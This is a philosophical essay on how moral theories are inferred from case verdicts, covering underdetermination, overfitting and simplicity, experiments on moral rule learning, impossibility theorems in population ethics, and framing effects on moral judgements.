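Suppose only five features of an act could matter: whether it kills someone, breaks a promise, deceives someone, benefits the person who does it, and has the consent of everyone affected. Each feature is either present or absent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 kinds of case. A complete set of verdicts marks each kind "permitted" or "forbidden", so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sets.

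Now suppose we have reliable verdicts on twenty of the 32 kinds. If we discard every assignment that conflicts with any of them, the remaining assignments differ only on the other twelve kinds. There are 2¹² = 4,096 of these, about one in a million of the original possibilities.

But the record alone gives no guidance about a kind of case that it does not contain. For each of the twelve kinds that nobody has judged, exactly 2,048 of the remaining assignments permit it and 2,048 forbid it, because every assignment that permits it can be paired with one that differs only in forbidding it. A twenty-first verdict would halve the number of assignments again, but those left would still be evenly split on each of the other eleven kinds.

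To generalise, we need some reason besides fit with the record to prefer one assignment to another. Computer scientists call whatever plays this role in a learner its *inductive bias*. We might, for instance, consider only theories that forbid a single combination of features, such as killing without consent. A combination can require, exclude or ignore each of the five features, so there are only 3⁵ = 243 such theories, and twenty verdicts may well rule out all but one. But if the true theory is not among the 243, we will not find it this way, however many verdicts we collect.

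### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman made a similar point about science in 1955 with an invented colour word, *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Our observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two claims imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

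We can easily construct a moral theory like this, on which it is wrong to break a promise made before 2050 but fine to break any later one. Every recorded verdict about promises fits this theory as well as it fits the ordinary rule. We reject the theory because we think a date cannot matter in itself. We are surely right, but we did not learn this from the verdicts. Nor is it enough to reply that the ordinary rule is simpler. Goodman pointed out that someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date to explain "green".

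Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in past generalisations, such as "green" rather than "grue". He called these words *entrenched*. Entrenchment is less reassuring in ethics, where "heretic" and "bastard" were entrenched for centuries.

Saul Kripke raised a stranger doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In a version of his example, a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5. Her past answers fit both rules, and the sceptic argues that her past thoughts do too, since she could have meant any instruction to herself in either way. Whereas Goodman asked which generalisation we are entitled to make, Kripke's sceptic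 doubts that there is any fact about which rule she was following.

Suppose the people of a village have always condemned cruelty, but have only encountered it towards humans and farm animals. A visitor starts pulling the legs off crabs. Did their rule cover cruelty to anything that can suffer, or only to the creatures they live with? If moral facts are independent of us, this does not matter much, because the villagers' rule does not settle whether the visitor is acting wrongly. But if people's judgements help make moral claims true, there may be no answer about the crabs until the villagers decide.

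### Simplicity and error

Despite Goodman, most people would start with the simplest theory that fits. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), defend a preference for simplicity with a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. Measurements contain errors. A curve with enough adjustable parts can pass through every point, but it will then follow the errors as well as the underlying trend, and will predict new points badly. This is *overfitting*. Akaike showed how to estimate from existing data how well a family of curves will predict new data from the same source:

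score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the theory assigns to the data when its parameters are set to fit the data best. A closer fit raises it. Since each parameter lowers the score by one point, a parameter is worth adding only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

To use the score on moral verdicts, we have to assume something about how often people judge wrongly. Imagine a record of twenty verdicts, and a simple principle that matches eighteen of them. A second theory adds two exceptions and matches all twenty. A third just lists the verdicts. If we count each exception and each item on the list as one parameter, the scores are:

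| Chance that a verdict is mistaken | Simple principle | Principle with two exceptions | List of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6.5 | −4.1 | −22.1 |
| 30% | −8.8 | −9.1 | −27.1 |

The list does worst in both rows, although it fits the verdicts perfectly. The exceptions are worth including if one verdict in ten is mistaken, but not if three in ten are, because the two awkward verdicts are then more likely to be errors. This is only an illustration, since Akaike's result concerns fairly large amounts of data and quantities that vary continuously.

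The economist Robin Hanson (2002) draws the same lesson for ethics in *Why health is not special*. The more error we expect in our intuitions, he argues, the more we should prefer simple principles that depend less on context. If we distrust enough intuitions, this might lead us all the way to utilitarianism, though he says it need not. But simplicity cannot lead us there unless we trust some intuitions, since "Everything is permitted" is simpler than utilitarianism and we reject it because of our moral judgements. Hanson's argument also works best when errors are scattered. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake about a whole class of cases, the mistaken verdicts form a pattern, and a theory will score better for fitting it.

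It is also easy to cheat when counting parameters. Once we have found the two exceptions, we can write them into the principle and present the result as a theory with no adjustable parameters, which fits just as well but avoids the penalty. Forster and Sober raised a problem of this kind themselves. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* suggests weighing fit against simplicity only among theories that we have some reason to consider apart from the data we are fitting. Thomson's principle about diverting threats has no adjustable numbers, but she arrived at it by working through the cases it has to fit.

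A more basic doubt is whether simplicity is a sign of truth at all. John Norton argues in *Model Selection* that no universal principle favours simple hypotheses, and that scientists who appeal to simplicity are relying on background facts about their subject. An astronomer tries simple curves for a comet's path because she knows how gravity works. It is hard to think of a corresponding fact about morality. If Ross was right about our basic duties, a simpler theory leaves something out. Akaike's result does not help, because it concerns predicting more data from the same source, which in ethics means more verdicts from the same people.

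### Limiting the theories we consider

In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Harman and the engineer Kulkarni approach the problem through statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind machine learning. They explain that the theory defines a method's reliability as the percentage of errors we should expect from it. How much a method can learn depends on how many different patterns its hypotheses could fit. The *VC dimension* of a class of hypotheses measures this as the largest number of cases for which the class can match every possible combination of verdicts.

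For example, consider theories that forbid an activity if it kills more than a certain number of people a year, and that differ only in that number. Some of these theories permit a given activity and others forbid it. But if one activity kills 5 people and another kills 50, no theory in the class forbids the first and permits the second. The VC dimension is therefore 1. If we allow all 4.3 billion assignments in the five-feature example, the VC dimension is 32, the same as the number of kinds of case, which is why verdicts on twenty kinds implied nothing about the other twelve.

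When a class of theories has finite VC dimension and we have enough randomly chosen examples, the theory that fits them best will probably do almost as well on new cases as any other in the class. The theories do not have to be simple in any ordinary sense. But if all the theories in the class are bad, we will only find one of the least bad. The result also assumes that old and new cases come from the same source, whereas philosophers look for new cases that are unlike the old ones.

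### What people infer from a few examples

Psychologists have studied how people generalise. Parents mostly tell children off for what the children have done. These reprimands fit both "don't do this" and "don't do this or let it happen", which is closer to what a utilitarian would want. People often settle on the narrower rule. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that this is good statistical reasoning.

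May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the argument with dice. A friend has several dice, each with six to ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every result is below six. Any of the dice could have produced these results, but the six-sided die was (10/6)¹², or about 460, times more likely to do so than the ten-sided one. According to this *size principle*, when several hypotheses fit the evidence and each is contained in the next, the smallest is the most probable. A rule about what you do covers fewer cases than a rule about what you do or allow, so if the wider rule were the real one, it would be odd for all the reprimands to concern things the child did.

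*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post, describes experiments of this kind, in which people read examples of somebody breaking a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome. They extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent an outcome. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that even one example was enough. They suspected that people expect new rules to be narrow because most rules people already know are narrow. Following Goodman, they call this expectation an *overhypothesis*. In one study, they taught people either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules against allowing one. Those who had learned the second set were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing its outcome. In another study, learning three such rules had more effect than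 learning one.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use the size principle to decide whom a rule covers. They showed 480 adults an island with about a hundred inhabitants, divided in most versions into Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon, for instance. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers from one group and labelled each of them "against the rule". Participants then judged other creatures, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group and a visitor with a ribbon. If the rule applied to everyone, it would be a strange coincidence for all four offenders to come from a small minority. People took the rule to cover only the group they had seen in:

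- 54 per cent of trials when that group was 20 per cent of the population
- 45 per cent when it was half
- 43 per cent when it was 80 per cent
- 19 per cent when it was everyone on the island

The order matches the size principle's prediction, but people followed the principle only loosely. If the four offenders were a random sample, finding them all in a fifth of the population would favour the narrow rule by 625 to 1 (5⁴). Yet nearly half the responses favoured a wider rule. Partington and colleagues also found that adults and children preferred wide rules more than an unbiased statistical learner would. Children aged seven and eight took account of the proportions, while those aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone.

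People also need a default for acts that no rule mentions. They can assume that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, or that whatever is not permitted is forbidden. Nichols and Gaus studied how learners choose between these assumptions in *Unspoken Rules* (2018). In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated their experiment with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm where the mice have only two rules. Half of them learned that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half learned that mice must not visit those barns. They rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 1.93 in the group that learned permissions and 5.74 in the group that learned prohibitions.

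Adults and children can draw opposite conclusions from the same rules. Stegall and colleagues told another 40 adults that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns, and these adults tended to think that the green barn was not forbidden. Of 33 children aged four to six who heard the same two rules, 23 said it was not okay to go to the green barn.

These experiments show that people have an inductive bias, but not that it leads them to moral truth. As May points out, learners get most of their evidence from what parents or society count as a violation, and parents and society may be wrong. The size principle also assumes that the examples are a fair sample. Parents may seldom scold children for letting things happen because they seldom notice, in which case the lack of such reprimands is weak evidence about the rule. People can learn an overhypothesis from earlier rules, but they need some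 further bias to do so.

### Overfitting in moral philosophy

In *Moral Overfitting* (2024), Powers argues that philosophers run a serious risk of overfitting and have no accepted way to guard against it. She distinguishes moral laws from moral models. A law would hold without exception and help make acts right or wrong. A model takes the descriptive facts of a case and predicts whether the act is right, and it can be useful without being strictly true. Biologists have no exceptionless law of cell membranes, but they have a model that predicts what can pass through a membrane. Similarly, someone who thinks the right act is the one that will in fact have the best results might use "do what you expect to have the best results" as a model.

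Philosophers fit their models to pairs of cases and verdicts, such as the surgeon case and "he must not". Powers takes her example of a bad fit from Kant, whose principle that we must treat humanity in any person as an end makes no distinction between men and women. Yet Kant, like people around him, also accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers imagines a model that adds this superiority to Kant's principle as an extra parameter, though she does not claim that Kant reasoned this way. The addition is ad hoc, and similar additions could make the principle fit almost anything. With this one, the model also implies that inequality in pay and public life is acceptable. The addition also hides the fact that the verdicts about marriage were bad data. A stricter modeller would have left the principle alone and might have begun to doubt the verdicts.

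This is a good example of a bad parameter, but not clearly one of overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new data from the same source, and this one would probably have done well. If someone had asked Kant's neighbours about women's pay or women in public office, most of them would have given the verdicts the model predicts. Because they shared a prejudice, comparing the model with more of their verdicts would not have revealed it. Powers herself says the best way to diagnose the problem is to say that unequal marriage is wrong.

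Her worry fits the trolley cases better. The index of a 2022 book by Kamm lists 25 of them, many with variations. In Kamm's Tractor Case, the trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for the five people. If we turn the trolley, it will hit one man, and hitting him will stop the tractor. In Tractor Case II, the trolley presses a switch as it turns, and the switch stops the tractor, so hitting the man does nothing to save the five. Philosophers revise their principles to fit verdicts on cases like these, and some of those verdicts are probably mistaken.

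Scientists often check for overfitting by building a model from part of their data and testing it on the rest. Powers doubts that this would work in ethics. It is unclear which verdicts we should set aside for testing, or whether we have enough good ones to spare any. A forecaster who predicts clouds can look at the sky, but we have no such way to check whether someone should turn a trolley. The verdicts we set aside could show how well a theory predicts verdicts, but they might contain the same errors as the rest. Thomson ran a similar test when she applied her principle to the mayor's picnic, but she judged the case herself with the principle already in mind. Powers also sees little use in asking which answer most theories support, because theories agree about the easy cases and disagree about the ones we want to settle. She would use simplicity only to break ties.

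Powers proposes restricting the cases instead, giving priority to those that a simple rule can generate and that all call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "someone can harm one person to save many" generates both the switch and footbridge cases, so a model built for one should also work for the other. She thinks the tractor cases may need a more complicated rule. If the model gives a bad result there, the mistake may have been applying it to a tractor case. Someone looking for exceptionless laws could not say this. Powers admits that she has no exact test for when a rule is too complex, and that some cases like the tractor ones may turn out to be very important.

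But in the tractor cases, someone can also harm one person to save many. These cases add details to the switch case, but so does the footbridge case. The restriction also has a drawback, because philosophers invented elaborate cases to separate theories that agree about simple ones. In the five-feature example, each verdict we discard doubles the number of assignments that fit the remaining verdicts.

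### If there is no pattern to find

Particularists think that moral truths need not follow any finite set of principles. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. If Ann has borrowed a book from Bob, she normally has a reason to give it back to him, but she has none if she discovers that he stole it from the library. If all of morality works this way, a philosopher who ignores awkward cases to keep a theory simple will miss part of the truth.

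We cannot assume that an assignment has a pattern, because most of the 4.3 billion have none. Listing a verdict on each kind of case takes 32 binary digits, and whatever code we use, fewer than one assignment in a thousand has a description shorter than 22 digits.

The rule "Return what you borrow to its rightful owner" gives the right answer about both books, so Dancy's example does not show that there are no principles. A particularist will look for an exception to that rule too, and it is hard to know in advance whether the exceptions ever run out. People do learn from a limited number of examples how to apply the word "wrong" to new cases, and Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that nobody could do this if wrong acts had no pattern in common.

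A particularist can answer that we learn to recognise wrong acts as we learn to recognise faces, without being able to state a rule. Harman and Kulkarni describe a kind of inference that would suit this answer, *transduction*, in which a learner goes from old examples to a new case without first choosing a general rule. But the learner still has to treat some old cases as more like the new one than others, and the verdicts on the old cases do not determine which similarities matter.

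### Very large numbers and very small chances

Theories that agree about everyday cases can disagree sharply about cases far outside anyone's experience. Suppose that on one theory, the value of saving *n* lives is simply *n*. On another, it is

1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−*n*/1,000,000))

so each further life adds slightly less, and the total never reaches a million. The value of saving five lives is 5 on the first theory and about 4.99999 on the second. Both theories prefer an even chance of saving eight people to the certainty of saving three. No verdict about a lifeboat or a hospital ward is likely to separate them.

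Suppose a government can either save 10 million people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving 50 million. On the first theory, the gamble is worth 25 million and the certain option 10 million, so the government should gamble. On the second, the gamble is worth about 500,000 and the certain option about 999,955, so the government should choose the certain option.

Very small probabilities can separate theories in the same way. One theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Another does the same but ignores any chance smaller than one in ten billion. They agree about seat belts and surgery, but they disagree when we can either save one person for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a hundred trillion. The first favours the gamble, because it saves a hundred lives on average, while the second favours saving the one person.

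Sometimes the everyday cases share a feature that hides the disagreement between theories. Some utilitarians want to maximise total welfare and others average welfare. If the same number of people will exist whatever we do, the two views always agree, because the average is the total divided by that number. They can disagree only when our choice affects how many people there will be, and most of the choices we judge do not affect this.

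We could collect verdicts about these extreme cases, and Powers's restriction would not exclude the cases, since a very simple rule generates them. But hardly anyone can imagine the difference between ten million deaths and twenty million, so we should expect many errors in the verdicts. By Hanson's reasoning, we should then rely on the simplest formula that works for small numbers, which would mean letting one person die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a hundred trillion. Many people would sooner give up the formula. Statistical learning theory cannot show whether they are right, because its results apply only to new cases from the same source as the old ones, and nobody has faced a choice like this.

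## Proofs that widely held judgements conflict

A record of judgements may be consistent with several ethical theories, or with none if the judgements conflict. The clearest examples of such conflict come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Philosophers and economists have proved that several judgements about such outcomes cannot all be true, though each is hard to deny on its own.

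### The mere addition argument

Derek Parfit set out the best-known argument of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose we can give each life a number for how good it is for the person living it. A life at 100 is excellent, a life just above zero is barely worth living, and a life below zero is worse than no life at all. Here are three populations:

| Population | Members | Total | Average |
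|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1,000 at 100, and another 1,000 at 10 | 110,000 | 55 |
| B | 2,000 people at 60 | 120,000 | 60 |

Suppose the extra people in A+ live on an island nobody else knows about. Their lives are worth living, and the original thousand people are exactly as well off as in A. It is hard to see how the islanders' existence could make things worse, so A+ seems at least as good as A.

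If we move from A+ to B, the better-off thousand lose 40 each and the islanders gain 50 each. B has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng turned the judgement that B is better into the principle that, of two populations of the same size, the one with the higher average and more equality is better. Rocché restates this principle in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*.

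B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, so B is better than A. That may not sound too bad. *Was lockdown life worth living?* quotes Parfit's own example of such a decline, in which people have worse housing, crowded schools and more pollution, but their lives are still well worth living.

But we can repeat the argument. If we add 2,000 people at 6 to B, then level everyone to 36, we have 4,000 people at 36. Each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by 40 per cent. After ten rounds there are 1,024,000 people at about 0.6, and if every round was an improvement, this population is better than A. Parfit called the general claim the *repugnant conclusion*. It holds that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living (as quoted in Zuber,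 Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*).

Most people reject this conclusion. Their judgement contradicts the two steps of the argument only when the steps are combined using *transitivity*, which lets us infer "B is better than A" from "B is better than A+" and "A+ is at least as good as A".

The small steps make the argument more persuasive. We could instead take one large step, adding 999,000 people at 1 to A and then levelling everyone to 1.2. The levelling raises the average from about 1.1 to 1.2 and removes the inequality, so Ng's principle implies that it is an improvement. But a thousand people fall from 100 to 1.2 so that the others can gain 0.2 each, and a contractualist like Scanlon would presumably object. Anyone who rejects this large step still has to decide which of the ten small rounds to reject.

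### Arrhenius's theorem

The obvious place to resist is the claim that A+ is at least as good as A. Perhaps adding mediocre lives to an excellent population does make things worse. The philosopher Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore proved a theorem that does not rely on that claim. He showed that no ranking of populations can satisfy all five of these conditions:

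1. *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, the equal population is better.
2. *Non-elitism.* Imposing a slight loss on one well-off person is at least as good as leaving things alone, if it brings enough worse-off people up to her new level.
3. *Non-extreme priority.* Imposing a slight loss on one person, however badly off, is at least as good as leaving things alone, if enough other people go from barely good lives to excellent ones.
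4. *Weak non-sadism.* There is some number of miserable lives such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding the miserable ones.
5. *Weak quality addition.* Whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

The last condition is weaker than it may look. Suppose we can add either 1,000 people at welfare level 100, or 1,000 people at −100 and a million at 0.3. The second option has the higher total, 200,000 against 100,000, so total utilitarianism implies that it is better. On this view, enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of suffering. Arrhenius calls this the *very repugnant conclusion*. Someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness could accept the repugnant conclusion and still reject this one.

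The proof goes round in a circle. Let levels 1, 2 and 3 be the three lowest levels at which a life is worth living, and consider five populations:

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | many excellent lives and some miserable ones |
| Q | as many people as P, a few with excellent lives and the rest at level 3 |
| R | an enormous number of people, all at level 3 |
| S | as many people as R, all at level 1 or 2 |
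| T | the same excellent lives as P, and an enormous number of people at level 1 |

- P is at least as good as Q. Moving from Q to P makes some people miserable but gives many others excellent lives, and we can justify this by applying non-extreme priority over and over, one person and one small loss at a time.
- Q is at least as good as R, because excellent lives are a better addition than any number of lives at level 3.
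- R is better than S by egalitarian dominance.
- S is at least as good as T by repeated use of non-elitism. The people with excellent lives come down to level 2, and enough people at level 1 come up to join them.
- T is at least as good as P by weak non-sadism, since T adds lives worth living to the excellent ones and P adds miserable lives.

By transitivity, P is better than itself, which is impossible. The fifth condition compares excellent lives with a mixture of terrible and barely good ones. The step from Q to R relies on Arrhenius's proof that, given non-extreme priority, the condition also holds when we leave out the terrible lives. Anyone who wants to accept the repugnant conclusion but not the very repugnant one may therefore have to give up non-extreme priority as well.

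The theorem assumes transitivity, that we can sometimes tell whether one person is better off than another, and that a finite series of small steps connects any two levels of welfare. Even when a pain becomes so bad that friendship is no longer possible, the last step is a small one, because a slightly milder pain would already have spoiled most of the friendship. Arrhenius does not assume that we can compare every pair of populations or measure welfare in numbers, and his conditions are compatible with many views about what makes a life go well.

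The conflict also does not depend on knowing exactly who will exist, which is a feature of the trolley cases that Fried criticised. In *Population ethics under risk*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025) extend the problem to choices that might bring about any of several populations, as most public policies do. They assume that an option is better if it turns out better in some circumstances and no worse in any others. On that assumption, each impossibility theorem about populations yields another about gambles.

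### Giving up one of the conditions

Average utilitarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it implies that adding a person whose life is worse than nothing can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius named this the *sadistic conclusion*. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2025) gives an example in which ten people each have a welfare level of 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9, so on the average view it is better to add the one person.

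Other theories lie between the two kinds of utilitarianism. On *variable-value* views, an extra good life adds much value to a small population but hardly any to a very large one. Spears and Stefánsson, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, tested two of these views using plausible assumptions about how many people will ever live and how well off they are. They also assumed a very weak version of the claim that adding good lives does not make things worse. Under these assumptions, the two views came close to total utilitarianism and had implications that should trouble anyone who rejected it because of the repugnant conclusion.

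Sakamoto has found a ranking that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions and meets the usual requirements of equal treatment, efficiency, equality and continuity. It scores a population by adding two numbers. The first grows with total welfare but never exceeds a fixed limit, say 10. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which counts as zero if anyone is at zero or below. Population A scores more than 100, and a million people at 0.6 score less than 11.

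But suppose we add one person at zero to A. The geometric mean falls to zero, so the score falls to 10 at most, and a world containing a single person at 11 would be better. No improvement in the other thousand lives could make up for the added person. Sakamoto proves that any ranking which avoids both conclusions and meets weak versions of the usual requirements will have this problem for some population. His own ranking fits the judgements he had in mind but conflicts badly with this further one.

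Some philosophers reject Arrhenius's non-extreme priority condition without regret. Knutsson thinks it would be immoral to increase some people's happiness at the expense of someone who is suffering, so he thinks a satisfactory theory should forbid the trade-offs that the condition allows. He regards all of Arrhenius's theorems as "non-issues" for views like his. He also suggests that self-selection affects what gets written about population ethics. If he is right, judgements that look universal in the journals may be less common elsewhere.

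### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that "better than" is not transitive. Different considerations may matter when we compare A with A+ than when we compare A with B. We could then say that A+ is at least as good as A and that B is better than A+, but still deny that B is better than A. This lets us keep every judgement about particular pairs of populations, so it should appeal to people who trust such judgements.

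John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means, just as it is for "taller". A person who ranked the three populations in a circle would also be easy to exploit. She would trade A for A+, pay a little to trade A+ for B, and pay again to get A back. Temkin himself worries that without transitivity we might have no rational basis for choosing between almost any alternatives.

Giving up transitivity may not solve the problem. Arrhenius has restated his theorems as claims about what one ought to choose, without using transitivity. The result is a choice in which every available act is wrong. *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations* describes a similar result by Stewart, who replaces transitivity with the assumption that we can break a large choice into smaller ones without changing the outcome. Together with the two steps of Parfit's argument, this assumption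 implies the repugnant conclusion.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Rusonik and Gilboa cite Michael Huemer, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Johan Gustafsson as philosophers who dispute that the conclusion of the mere addition argument is repugnant. If they are right, the argument is a surprising proof, not a paradox.

In a joint statement, Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists, including Ng, Tännsjö and Broome, took the more cautious position that implying the repugnant conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate. Some of them think the conclusion is true, while others are unsure or doubt that it makes sense. Their agreement matters because many theorems in the field make avoiding the conclusion a condition. But they agreed only about how to test theories, and a reader who finds the conclusion incredible can still count it heavily against a theory.

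Two of the signatories, Spears and Budolfson (2021), make a more ambitious argument in *Repugnant conclusions*. They point out that the usual definition leaves out people whom our choice does not affect, such as the dead. Suppose 100,000 people live at −10 whatever we do. Adding 1,000 people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, while adding a million people at 1 raises it to zero. So even average utilitarianism implies that adding the million barely good lives is better. The same is true of Sakamoto's ranking if any unaffected person is at zero, because the geometric mean is then zero whichever group we add, and only total welfare makes a difference.

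Spears and Budolfson prove that a wide range of theories imply some conclusion of this kind. They extend the result to every ranking they consider plausible by also counting cases in which the population size is fixed but tiny benefits to many people outweigh large benefits to a few. They argue that if every plausible theory has a repugnant implication, such an implication cannot be a reason to reject one theory in favour of another.

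This shows that we cannot demand a theory with no such implications, but some may still be worse than others. Total utilitarianism implies the repugnant conclusion no matter who else exists. Average utilitarianism has such an implication only in special cases, such as when 100,000 other people are in misery, and someone might reasonably find its verdict there easier to accept. Spears and Budolfson reply that unaffected people are irrelevant to whether a choice is repugnant. An average utilitarian has no reason to grant this, since who else exists matters a great deal on her theory.

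### Which judgement should go?

Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false. He adds that, since a justified theory has to be consistent, we seem forced to conclude that no moral theory can be justified. The first claim follows for anyone who accepts all his conditions and transitivity. The second follows only if a justified theory has to keep every considered belief, which Rawls's method does not require. The theorem rules out every theory that satisfies the five conditions, which no single counterexample could do, but it does not show which condition to drop.

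We could drop the one we are least sure of. If someone's doubts about the conditions are independent, and she is certain of transitivity, there is a formula for how far her confidence should fall when she learns that the conditions cannot all be true:

new confidence = (*p* − *P*) / (1 − *P*)

Here *p* is her original confidence in one condition and *P* is the product of her confidence in all five. If she was 95 per cent sure of each, she should now be about 78 per cent sure of each, and she has no more reason to drop one than another. But a small difference in her original confidence can determine which one she should drop. If she was 99 per cent sure of four and 90 per cent sure of the fifth, her confidence in each of the four falls to about 93 per cent and her confidence in the fifth to about 26 per cent.

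Rejecting the condition we are least sure of will not settle the conflict for everyone, because people are unsure of different conditions. Knutsson is confident that non-extreme priority is false, while others would give up almost anything before accepting the very repugnant conclusion. A survey could record how sure people are, but we would also need a reason to think surer judgements are more often correct, and to check that we would already have to know which judgements are correct.

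Parfit proposed a stricter test. Rocché quotes his remark that to avoid the paradox by rejecting A+, we must believe that A+ is worse than A "without considering the rest of the argument". This rules out rejecting A+ merely to escape the paradox, but it is probably too strict. If a claim leads by valid steps to something we are sure is false, we have reason to doubt it, even if it seemed plausible at first.

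Another proposal is to rank judgements by their generality. Sidgwick trusted general principles most, so his followers might keep transitivity and Ng's principle and accept the repugnant conclusion. McMahan trusts judgements about cases, so his followers could insist that A is better than a million barely good lives and look for a principle to reject. They would not have to reject any verdict about familiar cases. Nobody has judged populations P to T, and Arrhenius proves only that suitable numbers of people exist, without saying what they are. People accept his conditions because of much easier examples, so a condition might hold for every population anyone has considered and fail for enormous ones. But unless we could explain why it fails there, we would only be adding an exception to escape the proof. We also cannot decide between Sidgwick and McMahan by using a record that contains both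 kinds of judgement.

Finally, we could discount judgements we suspect of bias. We have reason to distrust our reaction to the repugnant conclusion, because it involves numbers too large to imagine and because people who hear "barely worth living" may think of lives that are not worth living at all. But non-elitism and non-extreme priority also concern what happens when "enough" people benefit, so a general distrust of judgements about large numbers would weaken them too. We also need a view about what counts as a mistake. Suppose people react the same way to a million barely good lives and to a billion. A total utilitarian will say they are ignoring 999 million people, but someone who thinks that no number of such lives could be better than A will say they have understood the question.

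## Experiments on whether case judgements are stable and reliable

Impossibility theorems prove that a set of judgements contains a mistake. Psychologists instead look for mistakes by describing one case in two ways that differ only in something morally irrelevant, such as the choice of words, and comparing the verdicts. If Ann would permit an act under one description and forbid it under the other, one of her verdicts is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Psychologists call such a difference a *framing effect*.

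### The same case in different words

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was favoured by 72 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman gave another group the same choice but described the outcomes as deaths. When told that 400 people would certainly die under the first programme, only 22 per cent favoured it.

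These answers do not clearly show a moral mistake. People were asked which programme they favoured, and a classical utilitarian would permit either, since both save 200 people on average. Someone could favour one programme one day and the other the next without contradicting himself. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, describes a cleaner test, a 1996 experiment in which Petrinovich and O'Neill varied the wording of the trolley problem's switch case. People were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the description mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one, although everyone knew that five would live and one would die.

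*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments on this kind of wording, with 49,564 participants. It excluded studies that asked people only for a choice or preference. In experiments where each person read only one of the two descriptions, the groups differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22. With a difference of 0.50, a randomly chosen person who read the more favourable wording would give a more favourable rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 64 per cent of the time. With a difference of 0.22, the figure is about 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if wording had no effect. So wording influences moral judgements, but usually much less than in the disease problem.

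*Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined studies of 9,672 people and found that verdicts were slightly more utilitarian when people read a dilemma in a foreign language (0.23 standard deviations). The effect was larger (0.32) for dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as the footbridge case. It found no reliable effect on judgements of everyday conduct, which gives some support to Rawls's decision in 1951 to consider only ordinary conflicts.

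Later work has cast doubt on other reported influences on moral judgements, such as bad smells and dirty desks. McDonald and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) by Landy and Goodwin, which found that smells and cleaning products have less effect than many psychologists had claimed. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog goes further and argues that we should separate framing effects from "priming" by coffee cups and desks, because the priming effects are not real.

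### Whether philosophers do better

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reports that the order in which people read cases influenced philosophers' judgements as much as those of two comparison groups. People who read the footbridge case first tended to condemn both pushing the man and throwing the switch. People who read the switch case first tended to permit throwing the switch but still condemned the push. This is evidence against a reply moral philosophers might make, that they can rely on their own verdicts because they have years of practice with such cases.

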